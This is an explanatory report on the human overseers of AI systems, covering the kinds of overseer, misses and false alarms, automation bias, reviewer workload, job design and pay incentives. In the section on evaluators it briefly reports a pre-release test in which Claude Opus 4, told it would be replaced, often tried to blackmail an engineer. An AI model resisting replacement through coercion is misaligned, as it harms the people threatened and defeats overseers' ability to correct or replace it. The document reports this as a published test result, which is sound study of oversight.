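# Managing and motivating the people who oversee AI systems

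## Who oversees AI systems, and what the job requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of checking what AI systems produce or do, and correcting, stopping or reporting a system when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices, software firms and the companies that build the most capable AI models all employ people to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The paper calls oversight deliberate because an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them for it and give the role a place in its structure.

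An overseer is anyone whose job is to check, test, monitor or approve an AI system or its outputs. Their main task is to judge whether an output, an action or a whole model is dangerous enough to flag, stop or withhold. How well they do this depends on their skill and the quality of their software, and also on management decisions about workload, pay, how to respond to mistaken flags, and who can overrule whom. Most of the research on these influences comes from aviation, inspection, crowd work and ordinary offices, and it only partly applies to AI oversight.

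### Five kinds of overseer

The largest group of overseers rates or labels AI outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, describes one example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Large technology companies hire content moderators through subcontractors to train and check automated moderation tools. When a tool flags a post as harmful, a moderator has seconds to decide whether the post is harmful.

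A newer group reviews the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, waits for a developer's approval before it edits a file or runs most commands. Developers who review these actions are overseers, though their job titles often don't reflect it.

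Evaluators and red teamers (people who try to make a model fail) test a model before its public release. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer, and Anthropic published the result.

Company staff who advise on launches read such results and recommend whether a release should go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Outside assessors examine a model on behalf of someone other than its maker. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. An embedded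 assessor does similar work from inside the company.

| Overseer | Sees | Decides | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and labellers | One output at a time, often with little context | Which label or score it gets | At most that output |
| Reviewers of agents' actions | A proposed action and some record of the steps before it | Whether to approve it | That action, sometimes the whole run |
| Evaluators and red teamers | A model's behaviour under test | What counts as a failure, and how serious it is | Usually nothing directly |
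| Launch advisers | Test results and planned safeguards | What to recommend | Nothing alone, unless leadership grants a veto |
| Outside assessors | Whatever access the company grants | What to report, and to whom | Usually nothing inside the company |

Overseers have less direct power to stop something the larger it is. A moderator can take down a post in seconds, but an adviser assessing a model with millions of users can typically only make recommendations.

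Overseers also differ in when they act. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people catch a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour in aggregate and redesign or retrain it. They also include a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. Moderators and agent reviewers mostly work in real time. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because the overseer can still intervene before an output takes effect. For a dangerous model, the comparable chance to intervene comes before release and falls to evaluators, advisers and assessors.

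### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

All five kinds of overseer sort cases into problems and non-problems, and they can make two types of error. A miss is a real problem that the overseer does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag where there is no problem. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 chatbot outputs, 10 of them dangerous. If she flags 8 of the dangerous outputs and 50 of the 990 safe ones, she has made 2 misses and raised 50 false alarms.

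| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She flags | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| She lets through | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Her miss rate is 20% (2 out of 10), and her false-alarm rate is about 5% (50 out of 990). She is right on 8 of her 58 flags, or about 14%. A manager who sees only the flags will conclude that she is wrong six times out of seven.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real problems, which here is 1%. Safe outputs outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the safe ones produces more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were dangerous and her skill, measured by her two error rates, stayed the same, about 64% of her flags would be right. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because she scores 94.8% by sorting 948 outputs correctly, while a colleague who flags nothing scores 99%.

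Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight. The theory splits an overseer's performance into sensitivity and a flagging threshold, which it calls response bias. Sensitivity is how well she tells problems from non-problems, regardless of how readily she flags them. The flagging threshold is how much evidence she requires before flagging something.

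In the standard version of the theory, the reviewer's impression of danger varies from case to case along two bell curves of equal width, one for safe outputs and one for dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of dangerous outputs that she flags, here 80%. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64) = 2.48. Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of zero.

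Suppose her manager complains about the 50 false alarms, and she halves them to 25 by demanding more evidence. If her sensitivity stays at 2.48, she now catches 7 dangerous outputs instead of 8. If she instead lowers her threshold until she catches 9, her false alarms rise from 50 to about 114. Whether one more catch justifies 64 more false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It probably does when an agent is about to delete a company's records, but probably not when a chatbot gives a rude reply.

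Better knowledge, more time and better tools can raise overseers' sensitivity, or ability to recognise danger, but praise, blame and targets may only shift their threshold for flagging. A scheme that makes people flag more will reduce misses even if nobody has become better at recognising danger, so readers cannot distinguish the two effects in a study that reports only misses or only flags.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

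A reviewer can flag nearly every problem and still prevent no harm if nobody acts on her flags. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) therefore start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs to achieve it. They conclude that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions are met.

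The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button does not work. She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep destroys self-control, and so can a job so dull that the mind wanders, an effect researchers have measured in experiments on declining attention. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for the other interests at stake.

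In their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these come in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the setting. They wrote mainly about people who supervise a system in use, but they consider the conditions broad enough to cover many other roles in making AI, which would include evaluators and launch advisers.

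Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder, among them training, job design, time pressure, role conflicts and accountability (the expectation of having to explain one's decisions). Sorted by who can do something about them, they and a few close relatives look roughly like this:

| Condition | Management can change | Mostly out of management's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to override or halt; time to use it; training in how to intervene | Controls that the system's builder never provided |
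| Epistemic access | Time per case; practice on real system errors; subject knowledge among the people it hires | Systems that nobody can explain; tasks at which the system beats its checker |
| Self-control | Workload, rest, the design of the job | Temperament, except through hiring |
| Fitting intentions | Targets, conflicting duties, the response to an override | Private motives |

Every row has an entry in the middle column, and the organisation has the most influence over the last two conditions, where technical fixes help least. An AI company that builds its own systems can also change much of the right-hand column, since it can add missing controls itself. However, the links in the list are based on reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of them need considerable empirical research. Some factors may also both help and hinder oversight. For example, an overseer who has to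 file a report after every override may check more carefully, or may stop overriding.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the problem with an imaginary hospital where a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. The doctors would struggle to know which of the tool's diagnoses to reject, and bonuses wouldn't change that. Management can only give them something the tool lacks, such as a further test or a second source of information.

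#### A skilled reviewer who cannot stop anything

In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Outside expertise was available but made little difference. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

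This is ineffective oversight under Sterz and colleagues' definition, however good the reviewer is at spotting errors. It may even do harm. The *In-Mind* article argues that the mere presence of a human makes people more willing to trust an AI system, so a doctor with no authority to change a diagnosis can give the system undeserved credibility.

Few launch advisers and outside assessors can stop anything themselves, but they have causal power to the extent that the people who decide change course on their advice. An organisation chart won't show whether this happens. Formal authority may also give an overseer little power in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers with a profiling algorithm that client advisers had the right to override. The EDPS reports that these advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers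 discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

#### A powerful reviewer with no reason to look

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, and the EDPS judges that they had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. But management's performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, so many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. Three of the four conditions for oversight were arguably met, but oversight still failed because the fourth was missing.

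This could happen without anyone at the agency wishing claimants harm. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, is consistent with this. It involved 1,400 professionals who worked in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system that either was or wasn't designed to limit bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when the company hadn't stated those interests. Deciding whether to release a model is very different from hiring or lending. But staff at an AI company usually know that it wants to launch, and I see no obvious reason why they wouldn't also tend to put their company's interests first.

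### What EU law requires, and what it leaves to the employer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must make it possible for them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

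- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the pull towards relying on its output too much
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

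The employer's duties are in a separate article, *Article 26*. As worded on the European Commission's page in May 2026, it requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Its next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities. Neither article mentions pay, targets, hours, time per case or the manager an overseer reports to. Shortly before the Act was adopted, Sterz and colleagues compared it with their four conditions and found power, knowledge and self-control in the text, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. A welfare agency with Robodebt's targets could give its staff a working override button and a training course and still argue, on a literal reading, that it complies.

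How strict the rule is in practice will depend on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the reviewer of the 1,000 outputs has an override button. To find out that she misses 20% of the dangerous ones, someone would have to mix in test cases with known errors and count how many she misses.

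None of this applies yet, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the amendments' most consequential change. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Article 14 also offers little guidance to people who test a model before release or advise on its launch, because it concerns systems in use.

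### Automation bias

Article 14 calls the second item in the list above automation bias. The term came out of aviation research in the 1990s and refers to the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

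Suppose the chatbot reviewer gets a software filter that highlights suspicious outputs. She makes an omission error if she stops reading the unmarked outputs and lets a dangerous one through. She makes a commission error if the filter marks a harmless output as dangerous and she flags it, even though the text is plainly innocent. Omission errors always produce misses, while commission errors can produce misses or false alarms, because the wrong instruction may be to approve an output or to block it.

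Even experienced reviewers can be misled by an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not reliably help either. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians received recommendations on antidepressants, some of them wrong, and their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Both studies concern medical decisions about single patients, where clinicians can check a recommendation against independent evidence, but a reviewer of an AI agent often has only the agent's own log and summary.

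Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is partly rational. When a system is nearly always right, it makes sense to focus on other things, and if nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit known in psychology as learned carelessness. One possible remedy they describe is to let overseers form their own view of a case before they see the system's answer. This takes extra time on every case, and at a base rate of 1%, about 99 of every 100 cases will not have needed it.

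## Attention, workload and the design of the job

People check a system less well when it is usually right. Researchers have found three causes: attention fades during a long watch, searchers miss rare targets more often than common ones, and people stop looking when a tool searches on their behalf. A manager needs to know which cause applies, because a rest break can restore attention but doesn't change how rare dangerous outputs are.

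### Fading attention and rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied fading attention, or vigilance decline, in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch a screen. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour session went on, and much of the increase came within the first half hour. Someone who watches an AI agent's log scroll past has a similar task, although a log offers more to read than a blank dial.

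People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, an artificial version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced most of the effect to a higher flagging threshold, meaning that people want more evidence before they report something rare. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changes little.

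### Letting the aid do the looking

Skitka's first experiment for NASA tested what happens when a tool watches for events on people's behalf. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Over eight flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It announced 94 of the 100 events and missed the other six. On six other occasions it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

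Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups worked for the same length of time and faced the same events, so fading attention alone can't explain the gap. The prevalence effect may explain part of it, because reliable tools make the remaining problems rare. An aid that announces 94 of 100 events leaves only six for the person to find.

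The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task.

However, students with the aid did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for students without it. A manager who tracked only average accuracy would see the improvement but not that people had largely stopped catching what the tool missed. The students were working for course credit and had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge. An adviser who has two weeks to study a model's test results has far more opportunity to notice a gap, if she looks for one.

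### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Skitka varied whether people had an aid, while Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied how good the aid was. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for a post that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right. Some recruiters worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI system and knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards the results.

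| Help | Recruiter's accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | n/a | 20 seconds |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| AI that is always right | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Regression estimates that adjust for the recruiters' backgrounds show that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is much weaker. The difference was not statistically significant when decisions were scored only as right or wrong (p = 0.52), and it approached significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only when the score also counted how confident the recruiters were. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a better AI leads people to spend less time on each application, but little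 evidence that it makes their decisions worse.

Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a simple model. A worker can accept the AI's answer without effort, or spend effort C to find out the truth for certain. She checks only when the AI leaves her with a probability between C and 1 − C that the candidate is good. Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI leaves her 85% sure, she checks and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she accepts its answer and is wrong one time in twenty. The better AI saves the worker effort but leaves her employer with more errors. This result depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth, but recruiters who worked alone in this experiment were right only 72% of the time.

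The economist Jason Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), concludes instead that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. He points out that the 85% accurate AI would have kept that score if the recruiters had done nothing, and that their interventions cut it to 74%. He also notes that the instructions for the two imperfect systems differed in more than the percentage. They said the better system had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had been performing "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which words the recruiters reacted to. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear again if the experiment were repeated, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

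His objection is strongest when the overseer knows nothing that the system doesn't. In other cases, a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the few mistakes that would do serious harm. Dell'Acqua scored all mistakes equally, so we can't tell from his experiment whether a reviewer would catch the harmful ones.

### Looking for reasons to agree

Even overseers who check the system's work may interpret what they find in its favour. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and overseers usually believe that the system is good. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in scalable oversight, the field that tries to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

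In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

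People alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model they reached 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. But they moved towards the model's answer less strongly when it was wrong, so their questioning had some value. In 72 cases, someone got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had simply changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the person got it to give contradictory replies or pieced the right answer together from several replies.

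In a second experiment, people were given long answers from a model and could research the subject online. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Managers who allow more time per case may therefore not improve oversight, because people can spend that time collecting support for the system's answers.

In an earlier, more hopeful experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and newer models know far more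 than those of 2022 and 2023.

### Twice the work for each reviewer

Careful checking also takes time, and AI output can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. The clearest record comes from software companies, where one developer traditionally reads another's proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

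By April 2026 the average active developer at the company produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
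| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still completed about three commented reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Apparently her capacity for detailed review was fixed, and the extra work got a lighter look or no human review at all. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. But it is unlikely that twice as many changes suddenly needed no comment.

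The share of changes that the company's developers reverted fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the reviews were. Developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided to undo the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate therefore doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is no better as a guide, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high one.

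The revert rate may have stayed flat because the reviews that disappeared had never caught many serious faults, or because the faults that got through have not yet surfaced. Only test cases with known errors could have distinguished between these explanations. The difference matters more for a safety team than for a software firm, since a security hole may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

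*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, gives no support to the idea that handing review to AI removes the problem of volume. Its interviews suggested that developers adopt AI review because they are already struggling with volume. The tools also add some checking, as 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

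#### How often people approve an agent's requests

A programming agent can ask its user for permission dozens of times an hour. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of such requests. It is hard to tell from this figure whether users approved requests without checking them, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1% were dangerous.

Another Anthropic analysis, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. It is unknown whether they catch more mistakes this way, and watching brings back the problem Mackworth studied, that attention declines over time.

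### What makes oversight a good or a bad job

Psychologists use the term work design for the content and organisation of a person's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. In the SMART model, a recent synthesis of this research, five features of work affect motivation and satisfaction over time. Work should be stimulating, allow mastery and autonomy, connect people with others, and make tolerable demands. Oversight can easily fail on all five, because the cases look alike, reviewers rarely get feedback on what they missed, software sets the pace, reviewers work alone, and the volume keeps growing.

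Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what overseers want. They ran four workshops, each with three people. The participants were computer science students and psychology researchers, all with grading experience. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exam exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

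Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, but soon found this impossible and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, and then felt bad about only taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail. This participant did much the same work but could see whom it helped, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

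The participants then designed the software they would have liked. Faas and colleagues sorted the ideas by the five features of the SMART model.

| Feature of the job | What it means | What participants designed |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks that use several skills and seem worthwhile | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | Knowing what the job is and how well one is doing it | The AI's confidence in its grades; statistics on the marks |
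| Autonomy | A say in when and how to work | Tools to sort the answers and choose which to check |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues and with the people affected | A board for sharing odd answers; comments to students |
| Tolerable | Demands that neither overwhelm nor conflict | Reminders to stop; no "accept" button on single answers |

Participants left the "accept" button out of the oversight tool because a button on every answer pulled them back into grading, when their job was to find out where the AI went wrong. They wanted to study its behaviour across many answers, which is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. When an agent is about to delete files, however, somebody still has to decide whether to allow that one action.

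Some of the ideas might make oversight more pleasant but less effective. One participant wanted to start with the answers in which the AI had least confidence, "where they need me most". This saves time if the AI's confidence is low when it is wrong. If its confidence is high, the overseer will skip the wrong answers, much as Skitka's students missed the events that their aid didn't flag. Several groups wanted to discuss grades with the AI as a colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias and over-reliance. Autonomy would also let overseers check whichever answers were easiest or most fun, as some participants talked of doing.

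The workshops produced twelve design considerations, but Faas and colleagues didn't test any of them. Twelve people described how they felt, but nobody counted how many of the AI's errors they caught. A satisfying job could plausibly help people miss fewer errors, because bored people stop paying attention, but that remains an assumption here.

### The strain of reading harmful material

Content moderators and red teamers face an extra demand because the material they work with can hurt them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Red teamers see similar material and also have to help create it. A tester checking whether a chatbot will assist an abuser has to write as an abuser would, and keep trying when the chatbot refuses.

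*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Sachin Pendse and colleagues, argues that companies should treat distress among AI testers as a matter of workplace safety. It compares testers to actors, therapists and conflict photographers, who also have to take on distressing roles or witness distressing events, and proposes ways to protect testers based on that comparison. The paper does not trial these proposals.

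Strain can also impair judgement by weakening self-control, one of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. A distressed reviewer might look away too soon and miss things, or might flag everything that resembles what upset her.

Rotating people through the worst material spreads the exposure, but it makes skill harder to build in jobs that take practice. A tester who moves to other work every few weeks may never learn how a particular model fails. Short breaks within the day avoid this problem, and aviation security already requires them. Under EU rules, a screener of cabin baggage should not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break, and must then do something else for at least ten minutes. The rule is meant to maintain attention, though, and breaks this short do not treat trauma.

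### Remedies that researchers have tested

Mackworth tested breaks, and Wolfe's group tested a way to counter the prevalence effect. In 2019, two Google researchers, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, tested a display change with working content reviewers. Skitka's second NASA experiment mainly compared one-person and two-person crews, but also varied their training and on-screen messages.

| Remedy | People tested | Result |
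|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of rest after each half hour of watching | Mackworth's volunteers | Detection did not decline as it did in an unbroken session |
| Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | Wolfe's volunteers | Fewer misses when targets became rare again |
| Training about omission and commission errors | Students in Skitka's flight simulation | They followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training; omission errors did not change |
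| Telling people that they must verify, or showing "Verify" with every instruction | The same students | No reliable effect on either kind of error |
| Showing the model's arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues' participants | Better accuracy when the model was wrong, but no reliable gain overall and less accurate probability estimates |
| Showing images in shades of grey | Content reviewers at Google | Less emotional impact |

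Telling people to verify everything, probably the first remedy an employer would try, was among the remedies that failed. Training people about the errors worked better, but the trained students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The training also did not reduce omission errors, which may matter more in AI oversight because a dangerous output that no filter has marked looks like all the others.

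Wolfe's bursts have the most obvious use in AI oversight. An employer could mix batches of known dangerous outputs into a reviewer's day and tell her afterwards what she missed, so that her threshold for flagging an output doesn't drift upwards. But all of these tests except the one at Google used volunteers in short sessions. None of those volunteers had done the job for a year, so the results may not reflect habits that take time to form, such as learned carelessness.

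Other advice is supported by less evidence. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms might build AI tools to keep their users engaged, even if this makes the tools somewhat less accurate. That would be hard to defend where a tool's accuracy prevents harm. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity alongside output, set targets for the depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reader. They base these recommendations on problems at one company and have not tested them.

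When a reviewer lacks time to read every output properly, deciding in advance to leave some unread can be better than skimming them all. Suppose she has 1,000 outputs to review, ten of them dangerous, and has time to read only 500 properly. If she picks those 500 at random and catches 80% of the dangerous ones she reads, she will find about four. Skimming all 1,000 is better only if she can still recognise more than 40% of the dangerous outputs at twice the speed. Her employer can also use the random sample to estimate how many dangerous outputs remain among those that nobody read.

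## Pay, bonuses and the effort to check

A reviewer with enough time still has to decide, case by case, whether to check the AI's answer or accept it. Checking takes effort, and her employer usually can't see how much effort she puts in. Economists have worked out how pay should affect that choice. Few experiments have tested paying people to check AI systems, and most involve people hired online for less than an hour. The best evidence about salaried staff comes from banks, factories and a patent office.

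### When accepting the AI's answer pays better

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a worker who sees an AI system's answer and can either accept it or work the case out herself. Her choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI, the probability that the AI's answer is right
- P_H, the probability that her own answer would be right
- γ (gamma), her reward if the final answer is right
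- β (beta), her penalty if it is wrong
- λ (lambda), what the effort of working it out costs her, in the same units

If she accepts, she can expect P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. If she works alone, she can expect P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Setting one against the other and rearranging shows that she does at least as well by accepting when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the reward is 10, the penalty is 10 and the effort counts as a loss of 2. Then λ/(γ + β) is 2/20, or 0.1, and an overseer who is right 85% of the time will defer to any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. If the AI is right 76% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 5.2 to her on average, and working alone is worth 5.0 after subtracting the effort. She therefore accepts, and her employer gets nine more mistakes per hundred cases than if she worked alone.

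This worker knows both probabilities and does what pays best, so she isn't being lazy or gullible. Higher stakes would narrow the gap. With a reward and a penalty of 100 each, she would defer only to an AI that is right at least 84% of the time. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change incentives, not to train people or explain the AI better. That doesn't quite follow from their formula, because training or tools that make checking quicker reduce λ, which also narrows the gap.

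The paper's remedy is a bonus, θ (theta), for each correct answer the worker reaches herself. The gap closes when θ equals λ/P_H, which in the example is 2/0.85, or about 2.35.

Most overseers also have a middle option: they can take the AI's answer and check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds this option to the model. With values from the paper's illustration, a worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. She is right 75% of the time, and the AI is right 65% of the time. If the effort of doing the task herself takes 2.5 off her payoff, her own work leaves her with 2.0 on average, while passing on the AI's output unchecked leaves her with 3.1. Whether she checks the output depends on how good she is at spotting errors. If she is bad at it, even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth to her, so she does none.

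Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in this ability can determine whether a worker does every task herself or hands every task to the AI. A bonus could therefore greatly change one reviewer's behaviour and leave another's unchanged, and neither result would be visible in the team's average.

### An experiment with three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better.

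One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had classified the picture themselves. The last group earned 3 pence plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence, available only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 on top of the £1 participation fee.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
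| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

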